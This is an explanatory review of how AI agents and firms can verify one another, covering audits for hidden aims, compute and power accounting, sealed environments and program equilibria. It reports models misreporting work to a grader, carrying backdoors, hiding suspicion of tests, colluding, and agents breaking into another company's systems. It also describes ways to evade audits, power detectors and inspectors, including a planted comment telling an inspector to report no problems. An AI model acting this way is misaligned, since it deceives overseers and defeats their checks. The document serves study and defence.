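A could also ask B's network what it intends to do. An honest network and one trained to deceive would both answer that they will share, so A learns almost nothing from the answer alone.

Models seem to have some knowledge of themselves. Before Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, many readily admitted the planted behaviour when asked. Karvonen and colleagues cite work in which models explained their own internal computations better than a different model could. Researchers can test this by inserting a known concept into a model's activations and asking the model to name it, and models sometimes succeed.

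A model may not report what it knows. In one training exercise, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. The descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, but nothing in its written output did.

A confession is stronger evidence than a denial, but it also needs checking. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads. When one of Treutlein's saboteurs was given the words "The next time I'm deployed," it continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. An auditor could check such a statement by looking for the behaviour itself.

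### When the prover wants to mislead

In most of these experiments, the auditors had the real model and could run it as they liked. A company under investigation may allow much less access. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days in OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigators had to keep to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

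If B's firm runs the network and sends A only the results, it can invent them. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with small classifiers whose developer sometimes returned the response to a different input. A probe given only the final answer couldn't detect the swap at all. It did better when given more of the network's internal activity, because the false record then had to be consistent with the input in more ways. The simulated developer chose substitutes that looked plausible but didn't adapt them to evade the probe, which B's firm might do. It would be safer for A or a neutral auditor to run the network.

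Even then, B's firm can prepare the network for the audit. It can try every published tool on its own network and keep training until none of them finds anything. The stronger training against confession in *AuditBench* was a simple version of this, and it was enough to make auditors do worse on average with white-box tools than without them. Real hidden aims may also be harder to find than those in the benchmark, which were planted by short, narrow training that tends to leave readable traces in the activations. No tool can be expected to find a cryptographically undetectable backdoor.

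The network may also behave well because it suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this suspicion in the activations of Opus 4.6. In a test of whether it would blackmail an engineer, one description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although the model hadn't mentioned any suspicion. Such descriptions appeared in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never expressed the suspicion in words. Nobody can observe what the model believed, but the signal generally weakened when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. An auditor of B could use this signal to decide which good behaviour to discount, which would be hard to do from B's answers alone.

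### When the auditor is less capable

Little of this evidence comes from auditors weaker than the system they audited. Claude Haiku 4.5 examined the older Llama 3.3, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 examined a version of the older and smaller Haiku 3.5. Barez, Wu and colleagues warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow.

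A doesn't necessarily need to be as large as B to detect its lies. Even the largest lie-detection probes had only about a millionth as many parameters as the models they were used on. But someone had to label the training examples as lies or honest replies, which requires knowing the truth. If B understands things that A can't check, A may be unable to label the examples correctly.

Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders can read more complicated ideas because they usually start as copies of the audited model. A would then be using B's own network to translate B's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that such a copy may report honestly even if the original wouldn't, because its training rewards a complete description. This is plausible, but they audited a fairly weak model with a planted objective, which is not strong evidence about a capable network that might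 try to mislead its translator. A could instead start from a different model that it trusts. Researchers have shown that this can work, but it may work less well because models seem to explain their own computations best.

Testing a hypothesis is usually easier than thinking of it, which helps a weaker auditor. B could explain how its network decides to share, and A could test the explanation by intervening on the activations it mentions. But unlike the compact proofs for small networks, these tests don't limit how much the explanation can leave out. The explanation could be right about everything A tests and still omit the mechanism that makes B withhold.

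## Showing that nothing else is running and that the agent will not change

Suppose the auditor finds nothing wrong with B's network, and an attestation convinces A that it is dealing with *Honest*, the program that contains this network. The two agents exchange data, and *Honest* passes A's data to B's security team, as the agreement allows. On another machine, B's firm runs a second copy of the network with a different prompt: "Find the weakest points in this company's defences." Someone on the security team gives this copy A's data.

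Every proof about *Honest* is still correct, but A now needs to know that no harmful program ran anywhere else. Evidence about one computer can't establish this, because B's firm could have run such a program on any computer it can use.

A can sometimes avoid the problem by keeping its data inside the sealed area where *Honest* runs, so that the second copy cannot use them. But this helps only if the misuse requires something that A hands over. If B's firm promises not to search for flaws in A's products, or a state promises not to train a more powerful model, the other side has nothing to withhold and must find out what else is running.

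### Accounting for computing power

One approach is to add up everything the prover's chips could have done and subtract the work it can show. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe a version for data centres. The prover declares its work, the verifier repeats parts of it to check the declaration, and a formula converts the work into chip-hours:

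$$\text{chip-hours accounted for} = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{peak operations per hour} \times \text{utilisation}}.$$

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the software achieves in practice.

Suppose B's firm has ten chips, and meters show that all of them were busy for 100 hours, so A has to account for 1,000 chip-hours. Each chip can do at most 100 units of work an hour, and A assumes they ran at 50% utilisation, or 50 units an hour. B declares 48,000 units of work, which accounts for 960 chip-hours. The remaining 40 chip-hours are far too few to train a large model but plenty for a second copy of B to read A's data.

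Suppose the firm's engineers raise utilisation to 60%. The declared work then takes 800 chip-hours, which leaves 200 for the second copy. A still counts 960 chip-hours as explained. An algorithm that gets the same results with fewer operations has the same effect.

A could protect itself by assuming a higher utilisation. But if it assumed 70%, an honest firm that reaches only 50% could account for just 714 of its 1,000 hours and would appear to be cheating. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. They suggest that the verifier could help honest provers reach the assumed figure, but A would then be speeding up its rival's software.

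An eleventh chip in another building defeats the calculation more simply. The calculation leaves out its hours, so the accounts balance whatever it does. B's firm could rent such a chip by the hour from a cloud company.

### Measuring electricity

The verifier also needs to know how much work the known chips did, and their power draw gives some evidence because every operation uses energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work a perfect power meter could rule out. The energy per operation depends on the number format and on the numbers themselves. On an NVIDIA A100 GPU, the most energy-intensive combination of the two used about 25 times as much energy per operation as the least. A cheater can therefore do the declared work in a way that uses less energy and use the energy saved for something else.

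Even if the verifier knew the format of the declared work, the meter couldn't rule out hidden operations equal to 1.16 times what the chip could do in that format over the whole period. The figure exceeds 1 because the hidden work could use a simpler format that runs twice as fast. In the worst case, the declared work takes 42% of the time, and the remaining 58% at double speed gives 1.16. This upper limit assumes everything favours the cheater at once, but the team also constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 on the same scale. With the strictest restrictions, including repeating the declared work under observed conditions, the upper limit fell to 0.059.

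The pattern of the current over time gives more information than the total. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one H200 GPU and fitted a statistical model to recordings of permitted work. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training, including when it ran as a second process beside permitted work. On a separate test day, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. However, the tests used only one GPU, a small network and an operator who didn't adapt to the detector.

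An operator can defeat the detector by cheating while the verifier records the permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the detector completely missed the hidden run that was hardest to detect. It also raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so the verifier would have had no warning. Kimpson recommends that verifiers supervise the recording and regularly test the detector with forbidden work that closely resembles permitted work.

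B's second copy would probably be harder to catch than hidden training. The copy answers prompts with the same network as *Honest*, so its current draw may look the same as that of permitted work.

### Filling the spare capacity

A could instead try to leave B's firm no room for a second program. If *Honest* needs eight of the ten chips, A can set puzzles that keep the other two busy. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tested four kinds of task:

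- finding an input whose hash is below a target, which takes many guesses to solve but only one hash to check;
- multiplying large random matrices, which keeps the parts of the chip that do most AI work busy;
- a chain of calculations in which each step needs the previous result, so that extra chips don't help;
- hashing data held in the GPU's own memory, which takes longer if the data have to come from elsewhere.

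The verifier sends fresh puzzles at random times and measures how long the answers take. A late answer suggests the chip was busy with something else. Monfared and colleagues call their measurements heuristic indicators rather than proofs. The eleventh chip could solve the puzzles, and a faster way of solving them would free up time on the other ten. Solving the puzzles also uses a lot of electricity for no other purpose.

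Memory is harder to free up with clever software. Suppose a GPU has 80 gigabytes and *Honest* takes up 50. A sends 30 gigabytes of random data and keeps asking for randomly chosen pieces. Random data can't be compressed, so B's firm has to delete some of it to load another network. If it deletes a tenth, 50 requests will expose the deletion with 99.5% probability. A must require quick answers, because otherwise the firm could keep the data on an ordinary disk.

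A doesn't have to send so much data. In *A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space* (2026), the prover computes a long output from a short input, commits to it with a Merkle tree, and later opens randomly chosen positions. It also proves that it computed the output correctly. The verifier rejects late answers, because a prover with enough time could delete the output and recompute it.

Other protocols overwrite a device's memory to show that no earlier program survives in it. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) found that one protocol covers the whole memory and has a formal security proof but needs the most computation. Another needs less computation but erases only a small part of the memory, and the two that need the least have no formal proof.

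According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND has proposed memory tests like these as a foundation for proving what a data centre is doing. The tests might work without refitting the data centre's hardware, but they can't reveal memory in a machine the verifier doesn't know about.

### Watching the cables and the building

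*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing devices on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world to hash all the traffic. An auditor can later choose hashes at random and demand the original data, which a secure facility checks by repeating the computation. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 such checks have a 96% chance of exposing at least one. The devices also change the timing of the traffic and rewrite its technical headers, since either could carry a hidden message.

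This design aims to keep the second copy's results from leaving the building unnoticed, but it doesn't stop the copy from running. Keeping results in would protect well against the theft of a newly trained model, which is a very large file, but a list of A's weak points is only a few lines long, so a tiny leak would be enough to reveal it. Cankaya and colleagues also assume that someone guards the building against other connections, and they leave undeclared machines out of scope.

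Guarding the building requires people on site. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. According to the *Summary* of the report by its publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), inspectors could count chips, look for tampering and set up cameras almost immediately. But they can visit only the sites they know about. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest tracking chips from the factory until their destruction and checking a random sample of locations and owners, though chips already in use would be hard to trace.

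### Agreements between states

A private firm can't demand all this from a competitor, but governments might demand it from each other. The most detailed plans are for agreements that limit AI development or use. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover both declared and undeclared work. The table gives their 2025 assessment.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Readiness |
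|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of what they run | Severe security problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices compare traffic between chips with the declared work | Analysis unsolved; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters compare power use with the declared work | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Ready to use; effectiveness unclear |
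| Interviews | Employees reveal violations or contradict each other | Simple, with precedents; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather their own evidence | Has precedents; effectiveness unclear |

A cheater will violate the agreement where detection is least likely. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations in known data centres but only 30% in hidden ones, a state that wants to cheat will build a hidden one. Several independent layers of detection help, because a secret data centre also needs builders, suppliers and engineers who might talk. The number of people involved can be large; OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. That protection may weaken as AI takes over more of the work, and running a second copy of an agent like B requires hardly any human accomplices.

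These plans aim to detect the use of thousands of chips over several months. They can tolerate an error of a few percent, which would hide many small violations. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power that a dangerous project needs, so a fixed margin of error becomes more serious over time. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) therefore considers how states could verify limits on research into algorithms. It lists 28 mechanisms, from search warrants to reviews of training code, and acknowledges that some aren't ready to use.

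### Between the check and the exchange

Even a complete inventory of B's computers describes them only as they were when it was made. A might check B at noon, and the firm might replace the program at 12:04, before A sends its data at 12:05. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use.

Some verifiers can't tell whether a report is current. Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, found that two schemes in this widely available open-source software for judging attestations didn't check whether a signed report contained the random number from the current session. In a test of one scheme with an emulated security chip, the verifier accepted an old report as new. Sokolov's fix compares the number in the signed report with the one the verifier sent, and with this change the verifier rejected the old report.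 The fix ensures that the report is fresh, but the machine can still change afterward.

B's behaviour can also change while its code and weights stay the same, because it depends on B's prompt and memory. A could ask for hashes of these, but if B remembers its conversations, the hash of its memory changes after each one. For a short exchange, the firms could freeze the memory. Over a longer period, they would need a rule about which changes are acceptable, and somebody would have to check every change against it.

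Repeated attestation leaves B's firm less time between checks to misuse A's data. If the firm needs one minute and A checks at random about once an hour, A has less than a 2% chance of checking during that minute. If A checks at random every ten seconds on average, the chance is 99.8%, but A may already have lost its data by the time it checks.

### Locks on keys and chips

Making access to the data depend on the check is safer. A can encrypt its data so that the chip releases the key only to a program with an approved hash, which an edited version wouldn't have. Baker and colleagues describe this as one use of confidential computing. The firm can still run other programs, but they can't read the encrypted data. An attack that forges attestations would get around this protection, because it depends on the chip.

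B will eventually need updates, if only to fix security flaws. The firms could agree that the chip accepts a new version only if both have signed it. A could then block an urgent repair to put pressure on B, so the firms might instead let the key expire on a fixed date and then renegotiate.

A stronger lock is built into the chip itself. *Compliance-locked* chips would block forbidden work, or slow down unless they regularly received a new licence. This could also address hidden chips, because a chip in a secret building would need a licence too. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a system that controls an AI chip so that its owner can make credible promises about future work. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the system could permanently disable the chip.

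No existing chip is tamper-proof against a determined state, and Baker and colleagues regard making one as a major technical challenge. Whoever issues the licences could also shut down a rival's computers. Requiring several parties to approve any shutdown would reduce that danger.

### Building a successor together

Under another proposal, A and B would agree on the design of a new agent, C, which pursues a compromise between their goals. They would build C in a neutral place where both can watch every step, then give it the data, money or authority it needs to carry out their agreement. A wouldn't have to inspect B, because it would have seen everything that went into C.

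The idea comes from online forum discussions about how advanced AIs might cooperate. One defender presented it as an interpretation of scattered remarks by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and did not know of a more specific version. The defender compared C to the United Nations or a jointly owned company, which people with different interests set up and then supervise.

A critic in the same discussion objected that this only moves the problem, because B could help build C and secretly keep a copy of itself, or build another agent that works against C. If A and B are far apart, they may also need two copies of C, and each would have to trust that the other's copy stays the same. The defender replied that the originals don't have to shut down, because C would serve both sides better and outcompete them.

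That reply works only if C controls most of the resources that matter. If B keeps half of its resources, its secret copy may be able to attack A while C honors the agreement. The critic is right about promises that cover what B will do elsewhere, since A still has to find out what else B is running.

The proposal works better when the parties can give C what they want to protect. If both firms give C their attack data and C returns only a list of the attackers that appear in both sets, neither a hidden copy of B nor any other secret program at B's firm gets access to the rest of A's data.

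C should also be as simple as possible. If it is a large neural network, A and B can watch the whole training run and still not know what the network has learned. A short program is enough to compare two sets of data, and both firms can prove in advance what it will do. They would still need to trust the machine it runs on, but they can choose that machine together.

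## Disclosing to a rival without giving away the rest

B could make A's checks much easier by handing over its weights, wrapper, prompt and memory. But even an honest firm has good reasons not to do this. A's firm could copy the network without paying to train it. It could also try millions of prompts on its copy until one made the network reveal confidential data, and then send that prompt to the real B. B's prompt may include the most its firm would pay in a negotiation. Even if it doesn't, A could rehearse the negotiation on the copy and use whichever opening worked best.

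Economists have long studied a similar problem with inventions. A buyer won't pay for an idea before seeing it, and has little reason to pay afterwards. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the clockmaker John Harrison, who showed officials his marine chronometer and then waited about forty years for his full reward.

### Revealing a price limit

Suppose A's firm offers to sell B's firm some old attack data. A would accept as little as 40 and B would pay up to 100, but neither knows the other's limit. A names one final price, which B thinks is equally likely to be 60 or 120.

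| | Chance of a deal | A's average gain | B's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B keeps its limit secret** | 50% | 10 | 20 |
| **B reveals its limit** | 100% | 59 | 1 |

If B reveals its limit, A asks for 99 and B accepts. This guarantees a deal and doubles the total gain from 30 to 60, but B's gain falls from 20 to 1. B therefore keeps its limit secret, and a deal that could have benefited both firms fails half the time.

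B would do better to prove only that its limit is below 120, if A then settles for 60. Or B's firm could write a false limit of 61 into its program and show the program to A. But A's firm could write a false minimum of 99 into its program, and the two programs would never agree on a price.

### Disclosure on conditions

In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) study agents that can make disclosure depend on what the other side has committed to do. They adapt an example about two countries disputing a territory. Suppose the territory is worth 1 and a war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 would win with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and country 1 thinks a strong army and a weak one are equally likely.

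Country 1 does best to offer 0.2, which is just enough for a weak country 2 to accept. A strong country 2 expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from war, so it refuses and they fight. Country 1 then expects only 0.2.

A strong country 2 could invite inspectors, and country 1 would raise its offer to 0.6. However, the inspectors would discover a weak point in country 2's defences, which country 1 would then attack. Country 2 therefore prefers war to inspection. If it can reveal everything on condition that country 1 has committed to offer 0.7 and leave the weak point alone, they can avoid the war. Country 2 then gets 0.7 and country 1 gets 0.3, which is 0.1 more for each than fighting.

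In the general model, each player submits a device that reads the other players' devices. The device decides to whom it will reveal its owner's private information and which action to take. The players can agree on a device with two rules:

- If everyone has submitted the agreed device, reveal the information and take the agreed action.
- If one player has submitted something else, reveal nothing to that player and choose the action that holds its payoff down.

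DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for these games. An outcome can be an equilibrium exactly when it is feasible and gives every player, whatever its private information, at least as much as that player could expect if the others punished it. Such outcomes can be efficient, meaning no player could do better without another doing worse.

An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges did not assume verified disclosure, so it also required that no player could gain by lying about its private information. The peaceful outcome above fails that requirement because a weak country 2 would claim to be strong. With verified disclosure, a weak country 2 couldn't pass itself off as strong.

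The theorem assumes that disclosures are true, that the devices bind their owners, and that the players share a trusted source of random numbers and the same initial beliefs about one another. The players must also settle on one of the many possible outcomes. DiGiovanni and Clifton call this an idealised standard that no present AI system or human institution meets. They doubt that independently trained networks could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated.

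The agreed device recognises only exact copies of itself, like CliqueBot. To avoid this, DiGiovanni and Clifton extend Oesterheld's simulating program, which sometimes cooperates without looking at its opponent. Their version uses shared random numbers to make all the simulations at one level stop together, so the process ends even with three or more players. A player can gain at most

$$\bar u\left(\frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right)$$

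by submitting a different program, where $\bar u$ is the largest payoff in the game and $\varepsilon$ is the probability of stopping at each level. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 2% of $\bar u$.

If A has to read B's program before B decides what to disclose, A may find B's secrets in the code. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the private information in a separate module. Alternatively, copies of both agents could inspect each other in a sealed box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to pass on something it shouldn't.

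### Partial transparency

Real agents often know something about each other without having the source code. A might have B's test results, or know which company trained B's network. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief, which assigns a probability to every program the opponent might be. The program works out whether it would cooperate with each candidate. It then cooperates with its actual opponent if the candidates it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least $\alpha$, its level of caution.

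Suppose A runs DupocBot and believes there is a 70% chance that B is another DupocBot and a 30% chance that B is a program that always withholds. A shares if $\alpha = 0.6$ but withholds if $\alpha = 0.8$. Unlike the original DupocBot, this version can lose, because it may share with a program that always withholds.

The team also proves when partial information is useless. Suppose each firm can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but takes a different action. Then equilibria without randomisation have only the outcomes they have in the original game, so both sides defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma. *Decoy* is such a replacement if A sees only the file that B sends.

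In the experiments, the team used eight programs and a Prisoner's Dilemma in which players score 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 3 and the other scores −1. Transparency, $t$, is the fraction of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that is removed by the information it receives. The team raised $t$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, at nine levels of caution. In one version, the information reflected how similarly two programs behave. In the other, it reflected how similar their code is. For each setting, the team computed the equilibria and simulated populations in which successful programs spread.

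Cooperation appeared abruptly as $t$ increased. With behavioural information and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at $t = 0.47$ was mutual defection, but at $t = 0.48$ a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. At a caution of 0.5, the threshold fell to 0.14 for behavioural information and 0.07 for information about code. Programs that required certainty cooperated fully only at $t = 1$.

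These results are for eight toy programs and depend on an assumption about an unsolved question in logic. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

Duclaux and colleagues present the result mainly as a warning that an AI system and its supervisor may need only a little knowledge about each other to collude. They cite reports that some of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems ended their own runs to obtain information for others. The owners of A and B would therefore want each agent to know how the other will handle the data, but perhaps not whether the other would help conceal a mistake.

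### Sending a small program to negotiate

The short programs that A and B could write to control the release of their data can also negotiate for them. Each agent submits its program to a neutral machine, where the two programs read each other's code, and the machine releases only their decision.

B could still send an honest negotiator, obtain a concession and then ignore its own side of the verdict. The theory of program equilibrium excludes this by treating a program's output as the action itself. In practice, the neutral machine can get the same effect only if it holds the data or money and carries out the verdict itself, which it can't do for a promise about what B will do next year.

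Stephenson and colleagues design such a negotiation for the sale of an invention, inside a TEE:

1. The seller gives its agent the invention, and the buyer gives its agent a maximum budget.
2. The seller's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent.
3. The agents bargain, and each then accepts or leaves.
4. If both accept, the TEE releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller. Otherwise, it deletes the whole session.

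Suppose the invention is worth 100 with the buyer's investment, and the seller could earn 40 from it without the buyer. Without protection, the seller shows nothing and gets 40. The model predicts that agents in the TEE split the extra 60 equally, so the seller gets 70 and the buyer 30. Agents can make mistakes, but the budget limits how much the buyer can overpay, and the seller's agent can reject a low price.

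Stephenson and colleagues also estimate how valuable a secret a TEE can protect. They divide the secret among TEEs from different providers, so that $k$ providers would have to collude to steal it. If $p$ is the chance of catching each provider and $C$ is the penalty, the secret is safe up to a value of

$$kC\,\frac{1-(1-p)^k}{(1-p)^k}.$$

With $p = 0.5$, this is $C$ for one provider and $21C$ for three. But a firm that can attack its own server in private may have almost no chance of being caught, and the safe value approaches zero as $p$ does.

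The design depends on the buyer deleting what it has seen, which a human can't do on request. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) analyses what changes when agents can credibly forget. Forgetting makes it safer to show information before a sale. It could also prevent some delays in bargaining, because an agent that forgets past offers can't hold out now to build a reputation for toughness.

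### How language models behave in a sealed negotiation

*Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested whether language models reveal more when they have evidence that the environment is safe. Ten models each played a seller with ten different inventions. One of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, also scored how much each seller revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| What the seller's prompt and tools indicated | Average disclosure |
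|---|---|
| No TEE | 0.303 |
| A TEE, with no attestation | 0.445 |
| A TEE, and the attestation passed | 0.468 |
| A TEE, and the attestation failed | 0.091 |

All ten models revealed less after a failed attestation than after the bare claim. After a successful one, seven revealed more and three revealed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.237 to 0.640, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.531. The experiment used no real TEE and simulated the attestation results, so it measures only how the models respond to such evidence.

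The models' response to the unsupported claim is the more worrying result, since anyone can write "you are in a TEE" in a prompt. An ordinary program should check the attestation and load secrets only if the check passes, so that their safety doesn't depend on how the network responds.

A network may also reveal facts nobody asked for. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes agents that made a legitimate request and added a confidential fact to support it. In one scenario, the same model leaked nothing when the researchers changed only the random seed. A small negotiating program is safer because its developers can leave out every secret it doesn't need.

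### Inspection in a sealed environment

If A needs to know something about B itself, an inspector can examine B inside a TEE and release only an agreed verdict. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, uses a language model as the inspector. With B as the owner of a private codebase, the procedure is:

1. B hashes every file and signs the list of hashes.
2. A and B check that the TEE runs the published inspection program.
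3. A sends a question. The inspector searches and reads B's files, and stops the audit if a file doesn't match its hash.
4. A receives one of four answers: true, false, unsure or error.

Rowstron tested this on the code for 21 computer-science papers. When the system compared each codebase with the wrong paper, it correctly answered every time that the code neither implemented the paper nor produced its results. But 18 of the 63 answers about completeness, quality and cryptography changed between the two runs, even though these questions concerned only the code. A should therefore ask about specific facts rather than matters of judgement.

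Rowstron emulated the TEE, and the inspector sent what it read to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so the code wasn't secret from Google. A model small enough to run inside the TEE would avoid this but might make a worse inspector. B could also plant a comment in its code that tells the inspector to report no problems. The signed record would preserve evidence of the trick, which might help A in court later but wouldn't stop B from getting a false verdict now.

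*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) proposes a similar inspection, in which a public model checks the private parts of a program during attestation. According to the paper, this would give users only a "soft guarantee".

### The first sealed test of a proprietary model

Inspectors can also test a network's behaviour in this way. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a rehearsal in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used the old model GPT-2 and public biology questions. Scher and Thiergart estimated that secure evaluations between states were one to four years away.

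*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, November 2026) reported the first test with real secrets on both sides. Google loaded the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into a TEE with one H100 GPU, and the evaluation institute AVERI supplied unpublished prompts about dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The design lets either side hide parts of its code, provided the hidden parts call only approved functions that can't send data out. It is meant to release only overall scores, although in this trial AVERI's staff evaluated the model's answers.

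The trial shows that a large company and an outside evaluator can agree to such a test, but AVERI still had to trust Google in several ways. Some of Google's code was too hard to rewrite with approved functions, so AVERI couldn't check all of it. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the operating system builds. Google also owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that verified the attestation. A would want to separate those roles before relying on such a test of B.

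### What a verdict can leak

Even a one-word verdict carries information. Rowstron limits a session to about 40 questions. Each answer is one of four, so it carries at most two bits, and A can learn at most about 80 bits per session. That is far too little to copy a network or a 256-bit encryption key, but four sessions could reveal the key. B must therefore limit the number of sessions as well as the questions in each.

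Some secrets are much smaller, such as a price limit. If B's limit is a whole number from 1 to 1,000, A can find it with ten yes-or-no questions by halving the range each time. Sealed negotiations have the same weakness, because the firms remember whether there was a deal even if the machine deletes everything else. A could send negotiators with different minimum prices until it had located B's limit. The firms could prevent this by fixing their limits in advance and allowing only one session.

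Average scores can also reveal individual answers. If A gets B's score on 100 questions and then on the same 100 plus one more, it can calculate how B did on the extra question. The time an answer takes may also disclose information, such as how many files the inspector had to read. Rowstron suggests giving every answer after the same delay, for example 20 minutes.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* applies the same principle to data centres, where a secure facility would check the operator's secret records and release only a report in an agreed format. The proposal adds physical isolation, memory wiping and repeated computation on different machines to protect against leaks by any other route, but the parties still have to decide how much the report itself may reveal.

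### What a refusal means

If B refuses even a sealed inspection, A may suspect that B has something to hide. Economists call the strong form of this argument unravelling. Suppose three firms have agents that keep their agreements 90%, 60% and 30% of the time, and each firm can prove its figure at no cost. If all three stay silent, A assumes the average, 60%. The best firm then gains by proving its 90%. The other two average 45%, so the middle firm proves its 60%. A can now conclude that the silent firm's figure is 30%.

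This argument fails if honest firms also have reasons to refuse. B may lack suitable hardware, find the inspection too expensive, or fear that it would expose trade secrets. In the war example, a strong country stays silent because proof of its strength would also reveal its weak point.

What A can infer from a refusal depends on how many honest firms refuse. Suppose 80 of 100 firms are honest, and all 20 dishonest firms refuse inspection. If half of the honest firms also refuse, 40 of the 60 refusals come from honest firms. A refusal then lowers the probability that B is honest from 80% to 67%, which is still high enough for A to share under the original payoffs. If only four honest firms refuse, a refusal lowers the probability to 17%.

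Even when disclosure is free and a player can choose exactly what to reveal, it may stay silent, and its rival then learns only part of the truth. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a village whose warriors camp on a mountain, with stronger warriors higher up. Attackers will land where they expect the warriors to be, and the village wants them to land as high as possible, far from its houses. It therefore reveals the camp's height only if the camp is above about 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the village stays silent, the attackers learn only that the camp is below that height, and the two sides may fight although both would prefer a settlement.

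Improving sealed inspections would make refusals more informative, because fewer honest firms would need to refuse to protect their secrets. But B's firm must also believe the sealed environment is secure. After the attacks on TEEs in 2025 and 2026, an honest firm could reasonably refuse to put its weights in a machine its rival controls. A could test whether this is the reason for a refusal by offering an inspection in a data centre that B's firm chooses from a list of neutral operators.
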